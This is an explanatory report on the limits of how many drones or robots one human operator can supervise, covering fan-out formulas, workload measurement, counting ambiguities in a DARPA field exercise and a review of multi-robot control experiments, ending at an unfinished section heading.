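# Operator Capacity Limits as Drone Swarms Grow from Dozens to Hundreds

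## What does it mean for one person to control a drone swarm?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves, so that one person, the operator, can direct and monitor the group without steering each vehicle. The vehicles may fly, drive or sail. Robotics researchers often use the word "swarm" more strictly. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) reserves it for robots that each follow local rules and react to their neighbours, so that the group's behaviour emerges without an explicit plan. Armed forces also use it for groups in which a central computer assigns the tasks, and that wider sense is more useful for asking how many vehicles a person can manage.

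Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to calculate and measure fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can keep working at an acceptable level. Fan-out depends heavily on what the operator has to do for each vehicle.

### By hand, one by one, or as a group

Take a search of a wooded valley for a downed pilot, with 5, 50 or 200 small drones.

The operator can fly a drone by hand, watching its video and correcting its course from second to second. This takes nearly all of one person's attention, so 50 drones need 50 pilots and 200 need 200. Problems appear even when one person flies only a few drones. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone et al., 2018) reviews an experiment with small groups of drones in which manual control produced the highest workload, which rose sharply as drones were added.

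If the drones have autopilots, the operator can task them one by one, giving each a strip of the valley to search alone. Suppose each order takes 30 seconds. Tasking five drones takes two and a half minutes, and tasking fifty takes 25. Small drones often have batteries that last only 10 to 20 minutes, so the first will be back on the ground before the last has its orders. Tasking two hundred takes an hour and 40 minutes. Kolling and colleagues describe this as effort that grows in proportion to the number of robots. Adding a second operator doubles the capacity.

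Under collective command, the operator draws a line around the valley on a map and gives a single instruction to search it. Software or the drones themselves then divide the area into strips, assign them and keep the drones apart. Drawing the line takes as long for 200 drones as for 5. According to Kolling and colleagues, this requires the robots to handle their own interactions, such as avoiding collisions. It also saves effort only while the operator wants all the drones to do the same thing. If 40 of the 200 drones have to leave the search and circle a clearing, the operator must split them off as a subswarm, a part with its own task, and the effort starts to increase again.

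Operators can call up a predefined group behaviour, such as surveying a building, instead of composing each group command from scratch. These behaviours are called tactics or plays. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview, robotics professor Julie Adams compares this with a quarterback in American football picking a play and making small adjustments for the weather and the defence.

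Real missions mix these methods. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo flights to the front in which the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for the whole group. In the final minutes, the operator takes manual control, clicking to switch from drone to drone. Because of this shift from collective command to piloting, ten drones that arrived together would have to wait for the operator to guide them in one at a time.

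### Why armed forces want more drones per operator

The most obvious reason to have one person control many drones is staffing. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that each drone usually needs at least one trained person to steer it through all but the most basic tasks. A force that buys 1,000 cheap drones then has to find and train at least 1,000 people. The US Department of War's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme seeks software that lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department wants to use large numbers of low-cost, expendable drones while reducing the operator's workload. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which runs the programme's prize contest, hopes that operators will state the effects and priorities they want in plain language, which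 in theory an ordinary service member could do without special training.

Radio links are another reason, because a hand-flown drone needs an unbroken connection, with video coming back and steering going out, and an enemy can jam it. A group command is a short message, and the reply can be short too. Kolling and colleagues review an experiment in which operators who saw only a simulated swarm's centre and average heading performed about as well as those who saw every robot's position. The robots moved together in a foraging task, so the result may not carry over to drones scattered through a town, but it suggests that a swarm's operator can manage with much less data than a row of pilots would need.

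Hussein and colleagues observe that a swarm normally makes decisions orders of magnitude faster than a human does, so an operator who must order every move slows the whole group to human speed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine credits group control with doubling one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry does not say how many drones or operators were involved, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the control method.

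The number of vehicles per operator also matters for "meaningful human control", the requirement that a person understand the use of a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to answer for it. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO study on supervising uncrewed vehicles, Draper and van Breda (2012) predicted that when vehicles make some decisions on their own, the operator would have to judge quickly whether those decisions are appropriate and how they affect the mission. Commanding the drones as a group does not shorten this work if the rules require a separate judgement for each strike. Kolling and colleagues give the approval of weapons release as an example of effort that grows in proportion to the number of robots, because the operator must authenticate each release in turn. If a hundred requests arrive in ten minutes, the operator has six seconds for each, and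 it is doubtful that someone approving strikes at that rate is still judging them. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper on teams that control several drones, makes the connection to meaningful human control directly and calls for a fresh look at how armed forces assess and maintain it over such systems.

### Workload and how researchers measure it

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's mental, sensory and physical resources. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) divides it into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical components. The division matters because a person can run out of one resource and still have plenty of another. For example, an operator whose eyes are fully occupied by moving icons may still be able to follow a radio call.

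Overload is demand above a set threshold. Underload is demand so low that the operator's attention drifts and performance suffers. Adams and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100, on which overload starts at 60 and underload is 25 or below. They took these cut-offs from earlier models and experiments. A reading of 61 does not mean that the operator has failed, and Adams and colleagues note that more workload does not always worsen performance. Hussein and colleagues warn that a highly autonomous swarm can leave its operator with too little to do, and that after the swarm has performed well for a long time, the operator is unlikely to notice when it goes wrong.

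Researchers cannot observe workload directly, so they infer it, most often by asking people about it. In NASA-TLX, the best-known questionnaire, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, along with their effort, frustration and performance. It is inexpensive and records how the work felt. But people usually fill it in afterwards, from memory, and a single score for an hour's work can hide five minutes of much higher workload. It is also useless for a system that has to adapt to the operator's state in real time.

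Adams and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by asking operators for quick ratings from 1 to 7 about every ten minutes during a mission. The longest unbroken overload their sensors recorded lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and still fell between two ratings. Ratings are easiest to skip when workload is high, which is also when they are most useful. The team had planned to ask for one during the high workload a few minutes before this overload began, but a distraction prevented it.

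A second method gives the operator an extra task and uses performance on it to measure spare capacity. In one experiment that Hussein and colleagues review, participants listened for odd tones in a series while they carried out a tracking task. Those whose system switched between manual and automatic control according to their brain activity did better on the tones than the comparison groups, which suggests they had more attention to spare. However, the extra task uses up some of the capacity it is supposed to measure, and a listening task may miss an overload that is mainly visual. It is also hard to justify asking someone to count tones while controlling real aircraft near people.

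Body sensors can measure workload without interrupting the operator. Adams and colleagues recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise, and used them to estimate workload every five seconds. But heart rate responds to much besides the task. During one mission before a crowd of official visitors, an operator's estimated physical workload passed 60, although the researchers knew the operator was not moving nearly enough to explain it. The operator had just reported a stress level close to the maximum. As the mission began, the operator's own ratings gave a total workload of about 32 out of 100, while the sensor-based estimate was about 54. The operators also wore virtual-reality headsets that left no room for the team's eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload from an existing model. This is a serious omission because the job consists largely of watching.

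### What "one operator, 100 drones" can count

Counting the drones is almost as hard as measuring the workload. The "100" in "one operator, 100 drones" may refer to the drones a team owns, those it launches, those with an order (tasked), those carrying out an order (active), or those the operator actually attends to. A drone can be tasked but not active if it receives an order and then fails to take off, loses its link, or has its path blocked.

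Adams and colleagues report enough detail to show how much these counts differ. The table gives their figures for one operator's shift on 16 November 2021, during a field exercise of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

| Way of counting | The shift of 16 November 2021 |
|---|---|
| Owned | About 200 real vehicles in the team's system, 91 of them assigned to this mission |
| Launched | 74 different vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once |
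| Tasked | Changed by the minute; one large order was meant for close to 60 |
| Active | Fell steeply early on, as mock hazards knocked vehicles out of the exercise |
| Attended to | No direct measurement; the opening plan grouped the vehicles under eight tactics |

Depending on the row, the same person on the same morning controlled 200 vehicles, 91, 74, or eight groups. Later in the shift the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the number of different vehicles deployed reached 103. Only 91 real vehicles were available, so at least 12 of the 103 were simulated. Two days later the team had 190 vehicles available, 50 of them simulated, and deployed 110, but two operators shared the work.

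These totals also count every vehicle that set off at some point, not the number moving at once. In the Oregon State interview, Adams speaks of more than a hundred vehicles deployed simultaneously. One operator did have more than 100 vehicles tasked at the same time on 17 November, but they were simulated. This doesn't make the exercise unimpressive, but a bare "100" can hide a factor of two or more, so it helps to know which vehicles the figure includes and over what period.

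A large swarm may need only one operator and still need many other people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same DARPA programme, whose members filled five roles: swarm commander, swarm operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support. The commander set the objectives but did not command the swarm directly; the swarm operator turned the plan into tactics. In the exercise that Adams and colleagues studied, one person at a time usually issued the commands, while others swapped batteries, monitored safety and passed messages by walkie-talkie.

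### A ceiling that may have moved

The last count in the table, the number of vehicles or groups that take up the operator's attention, is the one that matters for human limits. Kolling and colleagues argue that a swarm's operator can treat it as a single entity "much of the time", and that robots can then join or leave the group without changing the operator's workload. If that were true all of the time, 2,000 drones would be no harder to direct than 20.

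The operator may also have to deal with problems that arise between commands. If each drone in the valley runs into something it cannot resolve, such as a blocked path, once an hour on average, an operator with 5 drones gets a call for help about every 12 minutes. With 50 drones the calls come every 72 seconds, and with 200 every 18 seconds, even though the command that sent the drones out took the same few moments in each case. A drone that fails without raising an alarm adds nothing to the operator's workload, and among 200 it may go unnoticed. The central question is therefore whether commanding the swarm as one entity removes the limit on vehicles per operator, or whether the limit remains because of work that a count of commands leaves out.

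## How is the limit calculated when drones are commanded one by one?

The usual calculation starts with how long an operator can ignore a single drone. Suppose the operator sends a drone to search one strip of a valley and turns to something else. The drone does useful work until it reaches the end of its strip, drifts off course, or stops in front of a tree, and then it waits for another order. If the drone works for a long time between orders and each order is quick, the operator has time to direct other drones in between. The fan-out formula uses these two times to calculate how many drones one operator can handle.

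Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed the formula for ground robots in the early 2000s, and other researchers soon applied it to aircraft.

### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, draw a robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls with the time since its operator last attended to it. The system's designer chooses a minimum acceptable level. Neglect time is how long the curve takes to fall to that level, and a robot with a long neglect time has a high neglect tolerance. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working acceptably again.

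Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a simple robot that drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle. In a denser wood it stops sooner, so its neglect time is shorter even though the robot is the same. Making the wood larger without changing the density of trees does not affect neglect time.

Each robot goes through a cycle of interaction, neglect and interaction again. If IT is the interaction time and NT the neglect time, the robot takes up a fraction IT/(IT + NT) of the operator's time. A robot that takes a quarter of that time leaves room for three more like it. The maximum number of robots is therefore one divided by the fraction:

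$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each drone needs 10 seconds of attention and then works alone for 110 seconds, its cycle lasts 120 seconds. Each drone uses a twelfth of the operator's time, so one operator can manage 12. The operator attends to the first drone from 0 to 10 seconds, the second from 10 to 20, and so on, finishing with the twelfth at 120 seconds, when the first needs attention again.

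With a thirteenth drone, a full round takes 130 seconds, and every drone spends 10 of them waiting. With 24 drones, the round takes 240 seconds and each drone works for only 120 of them, so the average number at work is still 12. In this model, drones beyond the limit don't increase the average number at work, but they don't reduce it either.

If each interaction still takes ten seconds, an operator managing 100 drones would have to leave each one alone for 990 seconds while dealing with the other 99. That is 16.5 minutes, about the whole battery life of a small drone, so each drone would get one order per flight. If the drones can still be left alone for only 110 seconds, each interaction could last only 1.1 seconds, including the time to see which drone needs help and why.

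A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its target. They also give the example of a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator would have less free time than before.

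### Neglect time and activity time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, arrive at the same formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. If three fit, the operator can look after three other robots during that time. The "plus one" in the formula counts the original robot, for a total of four.

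The two papers measure different things. Crandall and colleagues use experiments to estimate interaction time, which they define as the time needed to bring a robot to peak performance. In their first study, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. The software made each student leave a robot for a set period (10 to 60 seconds for the most independent type) and do arithmetic or guide a second robot instead. The researchers tracked how the neglected robot's performance fell and how quickly it recovered. Olsen and Goodrich are more cautious, because nobody can see when an operator starts thinking about a robot. They use "interaction effort", a number without units that they calculate from fan-out and neglect time. Researchers can use it to tell whether one control screen is better than another, but not to get a time in seconds.

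Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, replace neglect time with activity time, AT:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{AT}{IT}$$

Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, until it stops, finishes or gets a new command. Calculating fan-out from activity time requires no "plus one" because activity time can include part of the interaction. Olsen and Wood write AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is active. O is close to 1 for a car, which moves while its driver steers, and 0 for a factory robot that stands still while someone sets it up. If the drone in the example keeps searching while the operator deals with it, its activity time is 120 seconds and the fan-out is 12. If it hovers and waits, these fall to 110 seconds and 11.

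The two formulas differ by at most one vehicle in theory, but they can differ by much more in practice because activity time ends when the operator steps in, whether or not the robot needed help. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by putting simulated robots at random places in a maze and timing them until they got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use. Videotapes showed participants redirecting robots early when they saw a dead end ahead. Participants also set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots to get around obstacles.

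To test the activity-time formula, Olsen and Wood had eight people race to find ten targets with 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving at a time. The robots came in three types with identical controls. Average activity time rose from 4.4 for the simplest type to 14.4 for the type that planned its own route, and fan-out rose from 1.5 to 5.1. Interaction effort stayed between 2.8 and 3.1, as the formula predicts when the controls are the same. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the route-planning robots reached an activity time of 24.2 and a fan-out of 9.1, again with little change in effort.

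The races support the formula less strongly than they appear to. Over a long run, the average number of robots moving has to equal the rate of commands multiplied by the time each command keeps a robot moving, so activity time divided by fan-out is just the average gap between commands. The races did usefully show that people gave commands at about the same pace whichever type of robot they had, but the results could hardly have contradicted the equation.

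The pace did change when people had more robots in motion. In a later race, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of one type of robot. Between the highest speed and the lowest, the average number of robots participants kept moving rose from 1.6 to 4.4, and interaction effort rose from 2.5 to 3.5. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase in effort to monitoring the robots and switching between them.

Olsen and Goodrich break an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing that plan as a command. They expect the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows, and they suspect that understanding each new situation limits fan-out the most. Suppose an interaction takes five seconds plus half a second for every drone in the fleet. An interaction would then take 10 seconds with 10 drones and 55 seconds with 100. In the fleet of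 100, each drone would have to work alone for about 91 minutes, instead of the 16.5 minutes needed if interactions still took 10 seconds.

Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich note that software that always picks the robot making the least progress will keep picking one with a broken wheel, which the operator would do better to abandon. The operator also has to work out why the software picked that robot.

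### Adding the time drones spend waiting

In the 12-drone schedule, each drone needs help at the exact moment the operator becomes free, and the operator always notices. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, drop both conditions. A drone waits while the operator studies its problem and decides what to do. It waits in a queue if the operator is busy with another drone. It also waits if the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong, and that can last from seconds to minutes. Their formula is:

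$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

Here WT, the wait time, is the sum of the waits in the queue and the waits caused by a loss of "situation awareness", the operator's grasp of what is going on. Cummings and Mitchell count waiting during the interaction as part of the interaction time, so it does not appear separately.

Even short waits quickly lower the limit. The table uses the example's 10 seconds of interaction time and 110 seconds of neglect time, and rounds down to whole drones. Its last column shows the neglect time needed for 100 drones.

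| Wait time per cycle | Drones one operator can manage | Neglect time needed for 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16.5 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 8 | About 25 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 33 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 49.5 minutes |

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation. Twelve participants each supervised four aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. The aircraft started with planned routes and targets, which the participants changed when something unexpected happened. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

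Waiting time averaged 35 seconds in the queue, 82 seconds during interactions, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Some participants left an aircraft circling because they forgot to fire at a target, or let one fly into a danger zone without trying to turn it away. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in sessions with fewer changes of plan and 72% in sessions with more.

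When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier sessions into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop was with the version that armed and fired by itself. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed current problems. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is shaky. But even with four aircraft, unnoticed problems took up more time than queues and interactions combined, and the basic formula leaves that time out.

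The revised formula adds wait time to the denominator, which can count the same seconds twice. A queued drone doesn't take up the operator's attention. It is waiting because the operator is working on another drone, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Wait time also depends on how many vehicles the operator has, so a figure measured with four aircraft may be wrong for 12 and is of little use for 100.

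Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, checked both formulas against the same results. Twelve participants used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze, and performance peaked between four and six robots. The formula with wait time gave similar predictions whichever team the measurements came from, but they were too low, even though Cummings and Mitchell had intended the formula as an upper limit. The basic formula's predictions fell within the right range when the measurements came from teams of six or eight, but it predicted fewer robots when they came from smaller teams.

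Both formulas also allow the operator to be busy all the time, as happens at 12 drones. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit the operator to eight drones, even with no waiting.

### Drones that affect each other or differ in their needs

The calculation assumes that the drones are independent, which Crandall and colleagues define as no robot being able to do another's job or affecting another's performance. They also tested what happens when this assumption does not quite hold. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, used them to predict how long a team of three robots would take to collect nine goals, and then had 24 other people operate the teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, teams made up mostly of the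 less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. Participants spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, and the formula underestimated these teams because it assumed that no robot could do another's job.

Dependence between drones can also reduce the number one operator can handle. Olsen and Wood first started all their robots in one corner of the maze, where there was too little room to get many moving, and fan-out was low until they spread the robots around the edge. The effect may be worse when a gust of wind or a jammed radio channel stops all 12 drones at once. The operator still needs 10 seconds for each, so the average wait is 55 seconds and the last drone waits 110. The formula doesn't account for these effects because it assumes that drones need attention at evenly spaced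 times.

The calculation also assumes that every drone needs the same amount of attention. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues instead ask whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the rest of the team. One drone that needs frequent attention can lower the limit considerably. Suppose a drone with a damaged sensor can work alone for only 30 seconds. If the operator attends to every other drone before returning to it, there is time for only three others, and the limit drops from 12 to four. The operator can manage ten drones by returning to the damaged one after every three others, because each two-minute period then has time for three visits to it and one to each of nine ordinary drones. This works only if the operator knows which drone needs the extra visits and keeps to the pattern.

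The remaining assumption is a fixed standard for acceptable performance. In Crandall and colleagues' simulations, robots that followed a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of their capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. Robots that the operator steered directly, or told only what to do at the next junction, were at or near zero. An operator who accepts 30% of capacity can therefore leave a waypoint robot alone for more than half a minute, while one who insists on 50% has to return sooner and can manage fewer robots of the same kind. Lowering the standard may also lengthen each interaction, because the robot has further to recover, which would offset some of the gain from the longer neglect time.

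Crandall and colleagues repeated part of the work with a real robot in a condemned building, where the waypoint method lost some of its advantage. The robot's position estimate was imprecise, so points the operator marked on the map sometimes ended up in the wrong place. Neglect times measured in a simulator, where position data is usually exact, are likely to be too long for real drones.

### How long the operator is willing to look away

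Crandall and Cummings also found that neglect time rose sharply with team size, although the robots were identical, which is a problem for the basic formula. People with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting their routes, while people with eight usually left a robot alone until it reached its goal. Larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, which made the journeys longer, but neglect time, which the researchers had treated as a property of the robot, depended partly on the person's behaviour.

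In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long the robot can work by itself and how long the operator estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, which is an upper bound. Actual fan-out falls further below it as the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate grows. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, as Perkins and colleagues had predicted, and the new model was more accurate.

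Simplified arithmetic for the example drones shows how overestimating or underestimating the time they can work alone can reduce the number an operator keeps working. The drones can work alone for 110 seconds, so the potential fan-out is 12. An operator who trusts them for only 50 seconds returns to each one every minute and can manage six. An operator who trusts them for 170 seconds returns a minute too late. With 12 drones, each one then works for 120 of every 180 seconds, so on average only eight are working.

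To measure this, researchers need to know what the operator believed as well as what the robot did. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulations, modelled on escape-room games, that can record both. In the simpler one, a player directs robots one at a time to fetch coloured keys and open locks before time runs out. During each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work alone. The player then sees only countdown timers and paths based on those estimates, not the robots' actual movements. The true working time is easy to calculate because the robots travel in straight lines at a set speed. The software records how many robots are active each second.

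The second simulation adds walls, traffic and lists of tasks, so a robot may have to change its route. If the player interrupts a robot, the researchers add the time it has already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path. Heavy traffic can make this estimate inaccurate. Both simulations count any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot fetching the wrong key counts the same as one fetching the right key. The timers in the simpler version reduce how much the player has to remember, which a real control screen might not do.

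*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a follow-up study in a new test setting. The researchers varied the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the way people interacted with them, and the new model again predicted fan-out more accurately than the two older ones. After a correction for measurement error, its predictions also had an upper bound, whereas the number of robots the older formulas allow grows without limit as interaction time approaches zero.

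In the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) concludes from three experiments that making robots more autonomous is not enough to raise fan-out. The operator's attention also has to match what the robots can do. For one operator to command 100 drones separately, each drone has to be able to work alone for the full 16.5 minutes, and the operator has to be willing to let it. An operator who checks on each drone after eight minutes can manage 49.

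## How many separately commanded vehicles did people manage in experiments?

In experiments, people managed far fewer than 49 vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground robots. The main experiments published from 2004 to 2010 gave similar numbers.

The most direct way to look for the limit is to give people different numbers of vehicles and see where the team's output stops rising. Olsen and Wood decided this would take too much testing, because a realistic task lasts from 20 minutes to several hours and many people would have to repeat it at every team size. They counted moving robots instead. Their paper includes a curve in which output levels off as the team grows, but they sketched it from what they expected rather than from data.

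### The main experiments

In Olsen and Wood's experiments, the average number of robots moving ranged from 0.9 to 9.1. The average was lowest with the simplest robots at their highest speed, because they needed new orders so often that people could not keep even one moving all the time. Screen size and motivation also affected the count. The average for the route-planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0 on a smaller screen, which forced people to scroll around the maze. Some of the paid students made little effort in early sessions, and the counts rose considerably once Olsen and Wood turned the task into a race with cash prizes.

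Crandall and Cummings varied the team size in their maze experiment. Participants had eight minutes to collect objects and get every robot out before the maze "blew up". For each object they also had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying a target on video. With two robots, people collected just under eight objects on average. With six or eight, they collected only about three more and left more robots behind. Scores, calculated as objects collected minus robots lost, peaked at four to six robots. The object count understates the larger teams' extra work, because more of their objects came from deep in the maze.

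The highest figure is up to 12 missiles per operator, given by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. It comes from a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that the missile operators only had to manage the missions, because the missiles flew and navigated by themselves.

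Later writers often quote a looser figure. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo cite Cummings and colleagues for a practical upper limit of 12 to 16 robots per operator. If the 16 comes from the missile experiment, performance had already dropped at that number.

Humphrey, Henk and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the scalability of a multiple robot interface*, had 20 people carry out two bomb-disposal tasks, one with six robots and one with nine. Workload and situation awareness were both higher with nine, whereas situation awareness fell with more missiles. The control screen showed where the other robots were relative to the selected one, which may have helped situation awareness. With only two team sizes, the experiment could not show where performance peaks.

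Researchers in Pittsburgh tested larger teams of robots in simulated search and rescue. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) found that output rose when people went from four robots to eight and fell from eight to 12, while workload rose throughout. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) then compared the full task with each half of it.

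*Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, by Lewis and Sycara, describes an experiment in which 45 people each worked with 4, 8 and 12 robots. Fifteen did the full task, setting routes for wheeled robots through an office-like building, watching the robots' cameras and marking victims on a map. Another 15 only explored, and the other 15 only searched, using cameras on robots that followed routes taken from the explorers' sessions.

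People who only explored covered about as much ground as those doing the full task, so not having to look for victims hardly helped them. With 12 robots, people who only searched, and so didn't have to navigate, found twice as many victims as the full-task group. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) conclude in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* that navigation was the limiting task and that full-task operators could not successfully manage 12 robots. These papers share a design, several authors and probably much of their data, so they amount to roughly one experiment.

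The Pittsburgh researchers also compared live video with stored panoramic pictures, which people could search whenever they had time. In *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) found very similar overall performance with both across teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots, even though the stored pictures should have helped most with large teams, where an operator looking at one camera misses what passes in front of the others.

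Whetten and colleagues gave people six bomb-sniffing robots and checked every 30 seconds how many they were controlling. People working alone controlled an average of 3.5 robots. When two people shared the six robots, each controlled an average of 2.2. Whetten and colleagues argue that performance did not decline, so controlling fewer robots need not mean worse results. Their evidence is thin, because bombs found per person fell from 5 to 3.6, and although the drop was not statistically significant, the groups were too small to rule out a real one.

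| Experiment | People | Operator's job | Vehicles per operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and Wood | Groups of 8 | Set goals for robots searching a maze | 18 | 0.9 to 9.1 moving on average, depending on the robots and the maze |
| Crandall and Cummings | 12 | Set goals, identify objects, get robots out in time | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Best score with 4 to 6 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 42 | Redirect missiles that fly themselves | 8, 12, 16 | Performance significantly worse with 16 |
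| Humphrey and colleagues | 20 | Defuse bombs | 6, 9 | Higher workload and better situation awareness with 9 |
| Lee and colleagues, full task | 15 | Set routes, watch cameras, mark victims | 4, 8, 12 | Best team output with 8 |
| Lee and colleagues, search only | 15 | Watch cameras, mark victims | 4, 8, 12 | With 12, twice as many victims as in the full task |
| Whetten and colleagues, working alone | 8 | Guide robots to bombs inside buildings | 6 | 3.5 in use on average |

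### Why the numbers differ

Much of the variation in these numbers comes from how automated the vehicles were. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide control into keeping a vehicle stable, navigating it and managing its mission. They argue that one person can handle more vehicles as automation takes over more of these jobs. In one study they review, Dixon and colleagues suggest that an operator responsible for both navigation and cameras could fully control two aircraft if the automation were reliable. Another study put the limit at five for combat drones attacking enemy air defences. Operators in that study performed well with any of the decision aids when the pace was slow, but did worse when it was faster.

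More automation can also let an operator control more vehicles, but less carefully. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which combat drones proposed plans for the operator to accept or reject. Operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and at higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects that were not targets. Dunlap and colleagues tested up to eight drones per operator but limited their final design to four.

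Wang, Lewis and Chien found a similar result in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, where pairs of people shared 24 search robots. Pairs found an average of 15.9 victims when software planned the routes and 12.3 when they set the routes themselves. But they let victims pass out of a camera's view unmarked about 70 times with automatic routes, compared with 43 with manual ones. The automatically routed robots kept moving and covered more ground, which made up for the additional misses.

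A low vehicle count may reflect the task more than the operator's capacity. Whetten and colleagues' experiment had only five buildings to search, so extra robots had little to do. Olsen and Wood found that the number of moving robots fell towards the end of a race, when few targets remained.

The experiments also used different standards. Olsen and Wood counted any moving robot as active, even if it was heading somewhere useless, while Crandall and Cummings looked for the best score. In the missile experiment, 12 was the largest load at which researchers did not find the decline they saw at 16. Testing 13, 14 and 15 missiles might have put the limit higher.

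### Team output levels off while each vehicle does less

In the basic fan-out formula, vehicles beyond the limit add nothing but do no harm. Crandall and Cummings' results partly fit this, because the number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, but in the search results, output fell between eight robots and 12. Extra robots still take up attention and make it harder to choose which one to help next. Crandall and Cummings estimated that as the team grew, people less often picked the robot that would have benefited the team most.

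Lee and colleagues found that each robot contributed less as the team grew, even between four and eight robots, where total output was still rising. In a second paper on the maze experiment, *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings report average times that explain this kind of decline. With two robots, each interaction took about 18 seconds, after which the robot worked alone for 22 seconds and waited for 9. With eight robots, each interaction took 16 seconds, and the robot then worked alone for 52 seconds and waited for 68.

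Based on these times, each robot spent 82% of its time working or getting help in teams of two, 67% in teams of four, 57% in teams of six and 50% in teams of eight. Multiplying these shares by team size gives the average number of robots not waiting, which rose from 1.6 to 2.7, 3.4 and 4.0. Each extra pair of robots added less than the pair before, but there was no sudden drop to indicate a natural limit.

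The limit read from such a curve depends on how much of the time each robot must be busy. If the minimum is 80%, one operator can handle two robots. At 65% the limit is four, and at 55% it is six. At 50% it is at least eight, the largest team in the experiment.

A standard based on how busy the operator is gives yet another answer. The same times imply that operators were busy about 74% of the time with two robots and 93% with eight, so even two robots would exceed the 70% threshold that Cummings and Mitchell cite. That threshold is probably too strict here, because some of the work with two robots was optional.

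The team size at which output peaks depends on how researchers score output, so it isn't a fully objective limit. Crandall and Cummings note that the best team size depends on how much an object is worth compared with a robot, and their scoring valued the two equally. A force with cheap, expendable drones could accept more losses and give each operator a larger team. A rescue service with a few expensive robots would give each operator fewer. It might also care about accuracy, which declined in the search experiments as people took on more robots.

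### How little this says about hundreds of vehicles

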